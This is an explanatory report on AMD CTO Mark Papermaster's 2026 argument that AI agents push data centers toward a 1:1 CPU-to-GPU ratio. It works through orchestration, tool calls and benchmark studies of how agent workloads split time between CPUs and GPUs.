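# Mark Papermaster's argument that agentic AI shifts data-center demand toward CPUs

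## What Papermaster said at RAISE, and the terms behind it

Mark Papermaster is the chief technology officer of Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American company that designs processors. AMD sells two main kinds of processor to data centers. CPUs are general-purpose chips that run operating systems, ordinary programs and control logic. GPUs, also called accelerators, carry out many calculations in parallel, and most large AI models run on them. In July 2026 Papermaster argued that AI agents need far more CPU capacity than chatbots do, and that this need is behind AMD's recent rise. An agent here is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, has other software carry it out and reads the result.

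Papermaster made the case on stage at RAISE Summit, an AI conference held at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris on 8 and 9 July. More than nine thousand people attended, and by the organizer's own count four in five were founders or senior executives. The interviewer was Karim Jalbout, who, according to his RAISE Summit speaker profile, founded the consultancy Konstellation Advisory, advises company founders on leadership and AI sales strategy, and invests in young companies. CEOInterviews.AI, which publishes transcripts of interviews with executives, posted the twenty-minute session as *AI Compute* (2026). The site dates it 20 July, but Jalbout opens by looking back on the two-day conference as it is about to close, so the talk must have taken place on 9 July.

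A day earlier, Papermaster gave an interview at the same event to John Furrier of theCUBE, the video arm of the technology publisher SiliconANGLE Media. The same website hosts the transcript, *Mark Papermaster, AMD* (2026). It covers many of the same topics, with less about CPU numbers and more about why companies keep their existing software.

Jalbout began by saying he regretted not buying AMD shares six months earlier, and asked what investors had seen that he had missed. Papermaster first cited older causes: a competitive server CPU in 2017 and steady gains in market share since, GPUs that powered the world's top-ranked supercomputers, and AI revenue that grew from zero to $5 billion in a year. He then attributed the rise over the past six months to agentic AI.

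### A coding agent and the hardware under it

Software development is a good example of what Papermaster meant, and he has discussed it with Boris Cherny of the AI company Anthropic on AMD's podcast series *Advanced Insights*. Suppose a company has a program that calculates invoices. Its developers keep a set of tests, short pieces of code that run parts of the program and compare each answer with the right one. One test has begun to fail because the program returns $107.49 instead of $107.50. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it.

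The agent is an ordinary program that runs on a CPU. It first gathers the model's context, which is all the text the model receives for its next step. At first, this consists of the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. Software on a CPU then converts the context into tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and sends them to a server with GPUs.

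The language model produces its reply one token at a time. Each token requires multiplications over very large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of these at once. A CPU consists of cores, independent processing units that each follow their own sequence of instructions. Cores handle branching work well, such as opening a file if it exists and reporting an error otherwise. A server CPU has dozens to hundreds of cores. One core can run a test for one agent while another searches files for a different agent, so the number of cores roughly indicates how many agents' commands a machine can run at the same time. Udinmwen (2026), in *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*, described a cabinet of AMD equipment for agents with up to 32,768 CPU cores and 16 GPUs, or up to 2,048 cores per GPU.

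The GPU server also needs its own CPU. This host CPU receives the request, moves data into the GPUs' memory and starts each calculation on the GPUs. Papermaster used the older name "head node" for it.

The model first replies with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the call is to run the invoice tests. The model can't run anything itself, so the agent program reads the reply and starts the tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that stops a faulty or harmful command from affecting the rest of the machine. The tests run on CPU cores, which may be in the GPU server, another server or a different data center. The tests print an error message.

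The agent program adds that message to the context and calls the model again. The model's second reply is a request to read the file that handles rounding, and the agent program reads it from disk. The third reply contains a changed line, which the agent program writes into the file. The fourth is a request to rerun the tests, which now pass. The fifth is a summary for the developer. The job took five model calls on GPUs and four tool calls on CPUs. A chatbot that only explained how to correct a rounding error would have needed one model call and no tools.

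The context grows with each round. If it starts at 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, the fifth call contains 13,000 tokens. Together, the five calls send the model 45,000 tokens, most of them repeats. Servers can store earlier computations to avoid reprocessing the repeated text, but the agent program still has to keep track of all of it.

People in the industry call this work between the model and the tools "orchestration". It consists of starting agents, routing their requests, assembling their contexts and tracking where each one stands. In the slides for its product event later in July, AMD (2026) drew the same cycle, which runs from a request to sub-agents, inference and reasoning, tool use and finally a result. AMD labeled the whole loop "orchestration".

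### The argument in six links

Papermaster was answering questions on a stage, and he did not set out his reasoning as a list. Put in order, what he told Jalbout comes to this:

1. Agents run in parallel. Work that one team used to finish before handing it to the next now proceeds in many workflows at once, and agents create sub-agents for particular skills.
2. Context grows, because people give models longer and more complex prompts.
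3. Orchestrating all this happens on CPUs.
4. The tools that then do the work are existing CPU programs, mostly written for x86, the instruction set of the CPUs that AMD and Intel sell.
5. Data centers therefore move from one CPU for every eight or four GPUs (1:8 or 1:4) toward one CPU for every GPU (1:1).
6. AMD, already strong in server CPUs, gains.

Parallel work raises demand for both CPUs and GPUs. In the invoice example, the agent might start three sub-agents: one to look through the history of the rounding code, one to try a correction and one to write further tests. Each has its own context and sandbox, and each calls the model. If every sub-agent needs the same mix of CPU and GPU work as a single agent, total demand grows but the ratio stays the same. The ratio shifts toward CPUs only if agents need more CPU work per model call than chatbots do. Papermaster's case for 1:1 therefore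 depends mainly on how much CPU work the orchestration and tools require, and much less on the number of agents.

Longer context similarly adds work for both CPUs and GPUs. CPUs assemble and tokenize the text, and GPUs then process it through the model, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. Papermaster told Jalbout that bigger prompts have to be orchestrated and that this happens in the CPU. That is right for the assembly, but it doesn't settle whether a growing context adds more to the CPU's load or to the GPU's.

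Papermaster also spoke of an "orchestration and reasoning level" that takes much more CPU. But "reasoning" usually refers to a model generating intermediate text, which it does mostly on GPUs. The CPU handles the control around the model. AMD (2026) described what enterprise agents involve beyond the model more exactly in the program entry for a session called *Building Agentic AI with AMD EPYC CPUs* (EPYC is its line of server CPUs). It listed coordinating workflows, calling tools, applying guardrails (checks that block actions an agent should not take), enforcing policy and maintaining compliance.

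Speaking of tools, Papermaster told Jalbout that "everything runs on x86 CPU". That is too broad, because server CPUs with the rival Arm instruction set also run a good deal of software. He had been more careful with Furrier the day before, saying in *Mark Papermaster, AMD* that enterprises have run x86 for decades and are not going to move that installed base. That claim is easier to defend, because a program built for x86 must be rebuilt or run through a translator to work on an Arm chip. If the company's invoice software runs on x86, the agent should test its correction on x86 too. The reasoning is weaker for new tools not yet tied to either instruction set, such as a sandbox for short scripts that the model writes, and it gives little indication of which CPUs people will buy to run them.

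The 1:1 ratio counts chips, so a CPU with 64 cores counts the same as one with 256. Papermaster also did not tell Jalbout whether the CPUs are inside GPU servers or in separate machines. He described the CPU's older role as a head node, a controller for the GPU, then added orchestration and tools, and then gave all three ratios in one sentence. The old ratios presumably count the CPUs inside GPU servers, but orchestration and tools can run on separate machines. A data center could therefore reach 1:1 overall without adding CPUs to its GPU servers.

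AMD's products and forecasts allow for both arrangements. Its slides divide the data-center CPU market into AI host, general purpose and agentic. Helios, its rack-scale system of 72 GPUs, has EPYC CPUs built in, which Papermaster described to Furrier as the control of the rack. Helion, the cabinet with 32,768 cores, instead separates the running of agents from the model's work on GPUs, as Thomas (2026) reported in October in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs*. Analysts told Thomas that this separation could keep the GPUs busier, but that the resulting network traffic may complicate installation and reduce the savings.

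More CPU work does not translate directly into more CPUs either. When Jalbout asked whether computing would ever need less energy, Papermaster answered that racks used to run at a fraction of their capacity, and that parallel agent workflows can now use them much better. If that is so, part of the new work fits on machines that companies already own. How much fits depends on how idle those machines were, and on whether agents send their commands at a steady rate or in bursts.

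Higher demand for CPUs helps AMD only if customers choose its processors. Papermaster said AMD was "probably on a path" to have the largest share of the server market within a few months. In November, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) put the company's share of server processors at 35.5%.

### Who said what

The most quotable number from the session is that agents take four times as many CPUs. In the transcript, Jalbout introduced it as a quote he had read, without saying where. The Next Web's *AMD's CTO*, a news report on the talk, credited Papermaster with citing it.

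| Statement | Speaker in *AI Compute* | Treatment by The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take "four times more CPUs" | Jalbout, from something he had read | Credited to Papermaster, as four times the CPU work |
| AMD is worth "nearly a trillion" | Jalbout | In the reporter's own words |
| The share price went from about $200 to about $500 | Jalbout | Credited to the interviewer |
| Agentic applications use "more and more CPU" | Papermaster | Quoted |
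| The ratio moves from 1:8 or 1:4 to 1:1 | Papermaster | Absent |
| The tools are existing programs on x86 CPUs | Papermaster | Absent |
| AMD may lead in server share "in the next few months" | Papermaster | Absent |

Papermaster began his reply to the question containing the fourfold figure with general agreement, saying that everyone was seeing this, and then explained parallel workflows. He neither repeated nor disputed the number. He probably didn't return to it later in the session, because the website's table of figures from the interview, which runs as far as a remark at 19:10 about the manufacturing process of AMD's next CPUs, contains no fourfold increase. The Next Web also changed the unit. Jalbout spoke of four times more CPUs, a number of chips, while the article refers to four times the CPU work, an amount of computing. The two don't necessarily increase by the same amount.

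The news report also narrows the argument by giving orchestration as the reason agents need CPUs and leaving out the tools. Papermaster also said that the work agents do once they are coordinated has generally been done on CPUs. In the invoice example, that work is running the tests, which could easily take more computing than the agent program uses to keep track of its own state.

The valuation is Jalbout's too. He used it to tease Papermaster about AMD's status as an underdog, and Papermaster let it pass without comment.

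Both transcripts are secondary records and contain visible errors. In the transcript of theCUBE's interview, the RAISE Summit appears as the "Rave Summit". In the stage interview, the long answer containing the 1:1 ratio seems to merge two voices. Partway through, the speaker says that the subject is getting technical and that he "had to learn all this stuff", which is an unlikely remark from a chip engineer of forty years. A sentence later, he addresses Jalbout by name. The lines in between, on making GPUs more efficient instead of adding CPUs, are probably Jalbout's. The ratio comes before this passage, directly after the words "We have x86 CPUs", which only Papermaster would have said. The attribution of the fourfold figure is equally secure, because it appears in a question to an AMD executive about what his customers should do. RAISE Summit offers free recordings of all its 2026 sessions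 on YouTube, which are more reliable for exact wording.

On stage, Papermaster mostly added the reasoning behind a CPU-to-GPU ratio that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had already given. She spoke of a shift toward 1:1 around the company's results for the first quarter of 2026, according to TweakTown's *AMD CEO Lisa Su backs CPUs in Agentic AI debate*. A month before the summit, the trade-press article *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) linked the ratio to the spread of agents.

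### Whole-system design and AMD's interest

In both interviews, Papermaster described the CPU as one part of a system that has to be designed as a whole. He told Jalbout that AMD used to have a CPU division and a GPU division, and that the two now have to work together because a fast processor is of little use if data reaches it too slowly. He called keeping the processor supplied "feeding the beast". He said engineers have to find the bottleneck, whether it is in the network, the memory or the software, and remove it without starving another part of the system. He gave Furrier the same reason from the customer's side. SiliconANGLE's *AMD targets system-level AI infrastructure optimization as agentic workloads reshape enterprise compute* (2026) quotes him as saying that customers now look at "whole processes, not just one bespoke task", and that these need different computing engines working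 together.

AMD has bought several companies for this purpose, including the chip designers Xilinx and Pensando. It also bought ZT Systems, which built equipment for very large data centers, for $4.9 billion, according to The Next Web. AMD kept ZT's design staff and sold the manufacturing business to Sanmina to avoid competing with its own customers.

This qualifies the rest of the argument, because if the slowest component determines a system's speed, extra CPUs help only where they are that component. A coding agent whose tests finish in a second and whose model takes a minute to answer gains almost nothing from more cores. If the tests take twenty minutes, more cores could help a lot, provided the tests can run in parallel. On this view, no single ratio of CPUs to GPUs is right for every workload. Papermaster's advice to Furrier's audience, that customers should understand their own workloads,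 fits this view better than the 1:1 figure does.

AMD sells both CPUs and GPUs, so it has an obvious interest in the claim that agents need more CPUs as well as plenty of GPUs. According to TweakTown, Su likewise expected CPUs to gain without taking sales from GPUs. The summit also came two weeks before AMD's Advancing AI event in San Francisco, where the company announced that Helios was in production and that AI was speeding up demand for its full range of chips, including those for PCs (AMD, 2026). Papermaster has a personal stake in CPUs as well. His RAISE Summit profile credits him with leading the development of Zen, the CPU family that AMD's recovery depended on.

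Neither conversation tested him much. Jalbout told him early on that the market was "absolutely right" about AMD. SiliconANGLE discloses that theCUBE was a paid media partner of the summit, and says sponsors have no control over what it publishes. Papermaster cited no measurement or customer when he gave the 1:1 ratio. His evidence came from AMD's own use of agents, which he said had taken months off its chip design and cut some tasks from many months to weeks or days. Gains of that size would give companies a good reason to run more agents, but they do not show how many CPUs each agent needs.

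## Orchestration: how agents are coordinated on CPUs

Papermaster told Jalbout that coordinating agents is work for CPUs. AMD's brochure *Why is everyone talking about CPUs and agentic AI?* makes the same case to customers. It places orchestration, tool calls and requests to models "on the CPU side" and counts dozens of CPU tasks per agent request. This software does run on CPUs, but one task may be a routing decision that takes a core less than a millisecond, and another a software build that occupies many cores for minutes. The number of tasks is therefore a poor measure of how much CPU capacity they need.

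### One request through the orchestrator

The orchestrator is the part of an agent program that decides what happens next and keeps track of what has already happened. On its blog, Arm, whose instruction set competes with x86, describes a request almost identical to the one in the failing invoice test example and lists thirteen operations needed to handle it, from request parsing to final verification. Only the model call is mainly GPU work, although it can take longer than many of the other operations combined.

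The orchestrator first reads the developer's message, identifies the project, creates a record for the task and checks that the developer is allowed to use the agent on it. This is CPU work, much like what any web application does when someone submits a form.

Next it chooses a step. For a simple agent, this means calling the model after a user message or tool result, running the tool after a model reply that contains a tool call, and finishing after a reply without one. A CPU makes this choice almost instantly. Chen (2026) studied these small control decisions in *Ready Cohorts*. They also involve updating the task's record and checking its budget and permissions.

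The CPU then assembles the context. Coding agents send models far more text than they get back. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a week of records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, covering 3.2 million users in June 2026. A typical call sent the model 68,000 tokens and returned 247, not counting any intermediate reasoning. As plain text, 68,000 tokens take up roughly 270 kilobytes. A CPU core can copy that much text in well under a millisecond, but converting it into tokens takes longer.

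The model call runs on GPUs, which process the context and generate the reply. While the orchestrator waits for the reply, it uses almost no CPU time, so its core can serve other agents.

The model's reply is only text, so the orchestrator has to validate it before acting on it. It checks on a CPU that the requested tool exists, that the inputs have the right form and that the rules allow the action. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends doing this with a schema, a template that specifies the fields a reply must contain and the type of value in each. If the check fails, the orchestrator usually returns the error to the model, which requires another GPU call. Failed tool calls have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues found that they occurred in 9% of Copilot's turns (a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response) and could raise the computing needed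 up to fourfold.

If the call is valid, the orchestrator sends it to the tool. Many agents do this through the Model Context Protocol, a common message format for finding and using tools. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labor in which the model decides when to call a tool and software in the agent program controls access to it. The tool then runs as a separate program, usually on another CPU core or another machine.

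When the result comes back, the orchestrator stores it with the rest of the task's state, so that a crash does not wipe out an hour of work. This takes CPU time and storage. The GPU server also holds state, in the form of the model's saved computations for the context so far. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) report in *SAGA* that a session with 32,000 tokens of context can take up 2 to 12 gigabytes of GPU memory on a model with about 70 billion parameters. A tool may run for 50 milliseconds or for more than 30 seconds. During that time the server either keeps the saved computations, which leaves less memory for other users, or discards them and repeats the work later. In their measurements, agents spent 38% of their total time rebuilding what the server had discarded. A scheduling decision that takes almost no CPU time can therefore create a lot of GPU work.

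The orchestrator may also start sub-agents. It gives each one a task record, a context and a budget, and each then runs the same loop. In the travel itinerary example in AMD's brochure, one agent divides the trip into tasks, and sub-agents search for the parts of the trip and start further sub-agents. Most of the compute goes to the tools and model calls that each sub-agent uses, and little goes to creating the records.

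### Planning is mostly GPU work

Some of the components that coordinate an agent run on GPUs, so a software diagram can make the CPU's role look larger than it is. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* lists a planner, critics, a tool router and a safety monitor among an agent's components. The planner is often a call to the language model with instructions to write a plan, and a critic is a call with instructions to find faults in it. Both calls generate tokens on GPUs. The router and the monitor are more often ordinary code on a CPU.

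In the travel example, the model also divides the trip into tasks, and the CPU starts sub-agents from the model's list. AMD writes in the same brochure that orchestration agents "call models to plan and route work". A model that reasons longer before each action uses more GPU time while the orchestrator waits.

Chen's study allows a rough estimate of the CPU capacity that control logic alone needs. Chen replayed 851 recorded customer-service sessions, containing 9,031 model calls, at random times to simulate a service with 100,000 simultaneous sessions. In one simulated minute, the service made about 650,000 control decisions, or 11,000 per second. Chen did not measure the CPU time per decision. If each took one millisecond, 11 cores could handle them all. At ten milliseconds, it would take about 110 cores, which a single large server CPU can provide. Real orchestrators need more because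 they also encrypt messages, write logs and handle long texts. Even so, 11,000 model calls per second would occupy a great many GPUs, and the control logic alone is very unlikely to require one CPU per GPU.

Chen asked whether GPUs could also take over the control decisions. GPUs are efficient only when they process many similar items together, but agents reach their decisions at different times. In the main simulation, at most 43% of decisions could join a group of at least 256 of the same kind within 50 milliseconds, even with perfect knowledge of upcoming decisions. In a separate experiment, keeping a simple decision on the GPU was 1.19 to 2.39 times as fast as sending it back to the CPU and restarting the GPU. Chen did not compare this with a well-tuned CPU version, and the design still leaves passwords, tools and changes to outside systems to other processors. For now, Papermaster's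 claim that orchestration belongs on CPUs is well supported.

### Workflows steered by models and by code

The invoice agent's model chooses the next action after every result. In other systems, a developer writes the sequence in code and calls a model only for particular steps. A program for approving invoices might read the amount, compare it with the purchase order, and have a model draft a query to the supplier only when the two differ. *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI* (Raj, Wang and Krishna, 2025) classifies agents by whether the model or the host's code makes the decisions and by whether the path is fixed in advance.

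Code-steered workflows are much older than language models. The Agentic AI Foundation's *From Workflow Orchestration to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) notes that banks and supply chains have relied on them for decades. They remain common with agents. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026), a study of practitioner talks, found that companies automating a process end to end often use tightly controlled, predefined workflows. Some of the orchestration companies now run for agents therefore replaces software that already ran on their CPUs.

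In a model-steered workflow, every choice requires a model call. The Copilot records contain 760.5 million model calls and 774.7 million tool calls, a ratio of almost exactly 1:1. This ratio of calls has no direct connection with Papermaster's 1:1 ratio of chips. A user's message led to 6.6 model calls on average, and the agents initiated 87% of all model calls themselves. The CPU does its work in small pieces between these calls. Copilot's tools can also run directly in the developer's workspace, which is often on a laptop, and CPU work done there doesn't add to data-center demand.

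Using code to make routine choices reduces the number of model calls. If a fixed script could handle the invoice repair with two model calls where the agent needed five, the tests would take the same CPU time but the GPUs would do less work, so the CPU-to-GPU ratio would rise. A rising ratio can therefore reflect fewer model calls as well as growing demand for CPUs.

Code can also start many agents at once, and sometimes a model writes that code. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions from a harness, the program that turns a model into an agent. These instructions let the model write a script for the harness to run. In the example script, one agent reviews a program for bugs while another reviews its performance. The script starts another agent to try to disprove each finding, and ordinary code keeps only the findings that were not disproved.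 Checks on the bugs can begin before the performance review ends. If each reviewer reports three problems, the script starts eight agents in total, within the harness's default guideline of fewer than ten. The model plans the work once, on a GPU, and the CPU then runs the script.

Even when code controls the workflow, the amount of work can vary enormously between requests. *Scepsy* (2026) reports measurements of a workflow that uses beam search, a method in which a program keeps several partial answers and extends the most promising ones. One request needed only 24 calls to the model that writes the answers, while another needed 844, and completion times ranged from 9 to 264 seconds. The operator of such a service knows the program in advance but can't tell from a request how much work it will cause.

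### From serial to parallel work

Papermaster's main evidence that agents turn serial work into parallel work was the time AMD had saved in designing chips. Such gains are plausible in chip design, where engineers describe a circuit in code, run huge numbers of simulations to find errors, and then work out where to put its components. Many of the simulations are independent and run on CPUs. But chip companies were running them in parallel on large groups of servers long before agents existed. Agents can add to this by writing the tests, reading the failures and starting the next round without waiting for an engineer.

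Shorter projects do not necessarily need more computing in total. Suppose a design requires a million core-hours of simulation. That would keep about 230 cores busy for six months, or about 460 for three. AMD would need twice as many cores during the shorter project, but each design would use the same number of core-hours. Its lasting demand would grow only if it used the time saved to design more chips or test each one more thoroughly. That may well happen, since a company that can test faster has good reason to test more. But Papermaster gave no figures for core-hours before and after, and he didn't separate the time saved by parallel work from the time saved by writing code faster.

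Dependencies between steps also limit how much of a single job can run in parallel. If a ten-day task includes four days of steps that must run in sequence, adding agents cannot bring it below four days unless those steps get faster. Liu and colleagues note that these dependencies are particularly strong in coding agents, because the next action often depends on exactly what the last tool returned. NVIDIA similarly describes agent work as a long sequential chain with sporadic parallel bursts. It has a commercial reason to say so, since it promotes its Vera CPU partly on the speed of each core, but Microsoft's records from Copilot support the description for coding.

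An example from outside AMD has elements of both. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how the developers of .NET, Microsoft's open-source software platform, use scheduled agents to deal with failures in their automated builds and tests. Every twelve hours, one agent investigates the failures and files reports. Another reads the reports and attempts repairs, then either proposes a change or asks the responsible developers for help. Work on different failures could overlap, but the steps for each failure are still serial, because a repair has to wait for a report and a proposed change has to wait for a human reviewer.

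Most of the parallelism in a data center probably comes from having many users. A service with a hundred thousand active sessions can run many tasks at the same time even if each session runs one step at a time. Like sub-agents, additional sessions need GPUs as well as CPU cores.

### The Microsoft Azure and University of Texas study

The most direct evidence on how orchestration loads real machines comes from *Architectural Implications of Agentic AI Workflows*, published in August 2026 by Jirong Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin. They combined production data from Microsoft's Azure cloud with experiments on open-source agent frameworks. Swain (2026) reported in *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design* that a representative production request alternated between model calls, searches for suitable tools, tool execution and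 orchestration.

In a controlled experiment with the CORAL framework, a single workload grew into 580 model calls and 552 tool calls, and execution switched between CPU and GPU hundreds of times. The host CPUs were lightly used for long periods, but their utilization rose sharply when tools ran. Some GPUs were saturated while others sat idle. The researchers concluded that either processor can become "a transient bottleneck" and that a fixed allocation of CPUs and GPUs suits this kind of work badly. They also found that programs on the host need different resources, and that running several agents on one machine adds coordination overhead. They built a prototype, Agora, in response.

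The study supports Papermaster on the important point that CPUs are on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines when a job finishes. The next model call cannot start until the orchestrator has processed the last result. If a busy CPU added a tenth of a second to each of the 552 tool calls, and the calls ran one after another, the job would take 55 seconds longer, and a faster GPU would not reduce that delay.

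But a processor can be on the critical path and still be idle most of the time. Suppose fifty agents share a server with 64 CPU cores. Each agent repeatedly waits nine seconds for the model, then runs tests for one second on four cores. Every cycle needs the CPU, yet each agent uses its four cores only a tenth of the time. The fifty agents use 20 cores on average, less than a third of the server. If they run at unrelated times, they will almost never need more than 64 cores at once. If a script starts all fifty together, they may all begin testing at about the same time and need 200 cores. The tests then have to queue, even though average use is the same. *SAGA* lists bursty, correlated requests among the features that distinguish agents from older AI workloads, so the second case is realistic.

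Better scheduling can shorten some of these queues. *SwarmX* (2026) reports that, on a production cluster with several million CPU cores and nearly a thousand GPUs, a new scheduler for agent workloads handled up to twice as many requests as the old one within the same response-time limits. The new scheduler also cut 99th-percentile response time by 44% to 52%.

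## Tool calls: the work agents hand to CPUs

Since the control logic needs so few cores, Papermaster's case depends mostly on the tools. Robert Hormuth, AMD's vice president for data-center architecture and strategy, made the same argument in May, when he told SiliconANGLE (2026) that an agent will use "every tool, every software" to reach its goal, and that querying a GPU is just one of those tools. But tools differ greatly in how much CPU time they need.

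### From sandbox to result

In the invoice example, the tests need a sandbox to run in. This is usually a container, a group of processes with its own files and its own limits on processor time and memory. A container starts from an image, a stored copy of the system files, libraries and code that the task requires. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that images for coding tasks averaged 3.5 gigabytes, about seventy times the size of the images behind serverless functions, the small programs that cloud companies run on request.

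Each command then runs as a new process inside the container. The process ends once it returns its output, but the sandbox stays because the next command needs the files this one changed. *TideSand* (2026) notes that a sandbox can keep its share of the CPU for the whole task, even while the agent waits for the model.

Most tool calls finish almost immediately, but a few long ones take up most of the time. *TraceLab* (2026) examined coding-agent sessions with Claude and Codex and found that the average tool call lasted 16.8 seconds. With Claude, 70% of calls finished within a second, and together they took less than 1% of all tool time. Calls longer than a minute made up only 4.9% of the total but took 92% of the time. The CPU work of a coding agent therefore depends heavily on what those few long calls do.

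In the tasks that Zheng and colleagues studied, reading or editing a file took less than half a second, while shell commands averaged four to six seconds. Running tests took up 73% of the shell time with one model and 45% with another. In at least 85% of the tasks, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, as programmers do when debugging.

### Computing, waiting and GPU work

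Compilers, test suites and searches through local documents keep CPU cores busy while they run, and faster or additional cores can make them finish sooner. *AgentLens* (2026) measured how intensively tools use the CPU in ten agent frameworks by dividing each call's CPU time by its duration. A ratio above 1 means the call used more than one core on average. Nearly all calls had a ratio above 1 in four of the frameworks, and most did in five others.

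Other tools mainly wait for a reply over a network. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on a rented server with 24 virtual cores of an AMD EPYC CPU, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash model ran remotely. Web research agents spent 49% of their time waiting for outside web services and only 10.5% running tools on the server. They were among the slowest agents in the study but used the least CPU, averaging 14% of one core. Coding agents averaged 22%, and agents that searched local documents averaged 86%.

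A third group of tools runs on GPUs. Lu and Reda (2026), in *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads*, timed 19 tools on an Nvidia workstation GPU and an AMD server CPU. Eleven were more than five times as fast on the GPU, including speech recognition, handwriting recognition and search result ranking. Only three had no GPU version: web search, log analysis and PDF text extraction. The selection contains many small neural networks, so it is weak evidence of how often agents call such tools.

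The GPU's advantage also depends on the tool's own model already being in GPU memory. With loading time included, a single call was faster on the CPU for 13 of the 16 tools with GPU versions. A CPU may therefore be faster for an agent that transcribes one recording, but a service that transcribes recordings all day has good reason to keep the model on a GPU.

Logged tool time can also include GPU work, because many agent programs start a sub-agent through a tool call and record its entire run as tool time. Much of that run consists of further model calls, which use GPUs.

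### How much time tools take

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) is the study people cite most often for the importance of CPUs. It is the current version of *A CPU-Centric Perspective on Agentic AI*. Three of its five authors are at the Georgia Institute of Technology and two are at Intel, which sells server CPUs and so has much the same interest in the result as AMD.

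They ran five workloads on two machines. One had a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other had a 72-core Nvidia Grace CPU and a faster GPU, the Nvidia H200. The language models ran on the same machine as the tools and had at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

| Workload | Main tool | Share of elapsed time, Intel and RTX Pro 6000 | Share of elapsed time, Grace and H200 |
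|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from documents | Exact search of 115 GB of text | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry, large molecules | Calculation of molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |
| Answering questions from the web | Summarizing pages without a language model | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Coding | Shell commands and Python programs | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Mathematics | Online calculator | About 12% | About 23% |

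For mathematics, the figures cover everything outside the model. The model took 88% of the time on the first machine and 77% on the second. The widely quoted figure of 90.6% for tools comes from the earlier version of the paper.

The highest shares come from tools that do a lot of computation. The document search compared each question with the entire collection. Many commercial search systems use an approximate index that skips most documents, which would need much less CPU time. In the chemistry workload, the tool took most of the time only with large molecules; with medium ones, the model took more than half of the time on both machines.

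Faster GPUs raise the tools' share of a job's time even when the tools do no additional work. Suppose a coding job takes 100 seconds, 38 of them in tools and 62 in the model. If a new GPU runs the model three times as fast, the model needs about 21 seconds, the job takes 59, and the tools' share rises to 65%. Each job uses as much CPU time as before, but the GPU can now serve three times as many jobs per hour, so keeping it busy requires three times as much tool capacity. This supports Papermaster's argument better than the high percentages do. The measured rise may not be due to the GPU alone, because the two machines also had different CPUs.

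Zheng and colleagues found that a large share of the time, between 55% and 60%, also passed outside the model when agents worked only on coding. They ran the agent program Claude Code on software repairs from open-source projects, 33 times with the model Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet and 111 times with GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. Starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time, while running the tools took only 13% to 24%. Most of the start-up time passed while the container software adjusted file ownership in the large container images. An operator can hide much of this delay by preparing sandboxes in advance, although idle sandboxes tie up memory.

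*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of agents. Its benchmark suite, AgentSysBench, contains ten applications, from answering questions about documents to operating a desktop computer. In five of them, the parts other than the language model took about as much time as the model, or more. An agent that operates a desktop spent more than 70% of its time in the sandbox. One that conducts machine-learning research spent 90% of its time there, but its experiments ran in containers with GPUs, so not all of that time was CPU work.

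The split between model time and tool time can also vary within a single application. When Chang and colleagues gave Claude Code questions about films or databases, the model took up to 90% of the time, but tools took up to 84% when the questions required maps or Wikipedia.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) report the lowest shares of time spent on tools in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They ran Claude Code on five sets of tasks with two open models of about 30 billion parameters, on a server with two Nvidia H100 GPUs. Tools took 2% to 29% of the time, and the model took the rest. Souvik Kundu of Intel co-wrote both this paper and the one by Raj and colleagues, so their different results do not simply reflect a division between Intel and its critics.

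Context grew over many rounds in these runs, but the server kept its earlier computations and reused 85% to 99.5% of the input. As a result, 91% to 98.6% of the model's time went to generating new tokens. When too many agents shared the GPUs, their saved computations no longer fit in memory. Reuse then dropped from about 98% to 17% to 27%, and each request got up to two-thirds fewer tokens per second. An overloaded GPU server can therefore make the tools look less important, just as a faster GPU makes them look more important.

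General research questions had the highest tool share in this study, 28.7%. Many of those calls fetched web pages or started sub-agents, and Yuan and colleagues counted a sub-agent's entire run as part of the call that started it. In three of the set-ups, such calls averaged between 322 and 916 seconds. The 28.7% therefore includes a good deal of waiting and GPU work.

In studies of coding agents, tool calls take from less than 18% to as much as 65% of the time. The models, GPUs and tasks differ so much between studies that neither figure applies to coding agents in general.

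### Latency share and CPU use

A latency share is a fraction of elapsed time. To decide how many cores to buy, an operator needs core-seconds, the number of cores in use multiplied by the number of seconds. If a task spends *M* seconds in the model and *T* seconds in tools, and the tools use *c* cores on average, then:

- the tools' latency share is *T* / (*M* + *T*)
- the average CPU use is *c* × *T* / (*M* + *T*) cores

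Suppose two agents each spend 30 seconds in the model and 30 seconds in tools. During its tool time, the first waits for a website and uses 2% of a core, while the second runs tests on eight cores. Tools take up half of each agent's time, but the first agent uses an average of 0.01 cores over the minute and the second uses four.

In the *AgentCgroup* runs, more than half of the time passed outside the model, but the agents used an average of only 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Memory was the tighter limit, because a task could need two to four gigabytes at its peak. If each agent reserved its peak, a machine with 128 gigabytes had room for 32 to 64 agents, and even 64 would use less than 36% of its 24 cores.

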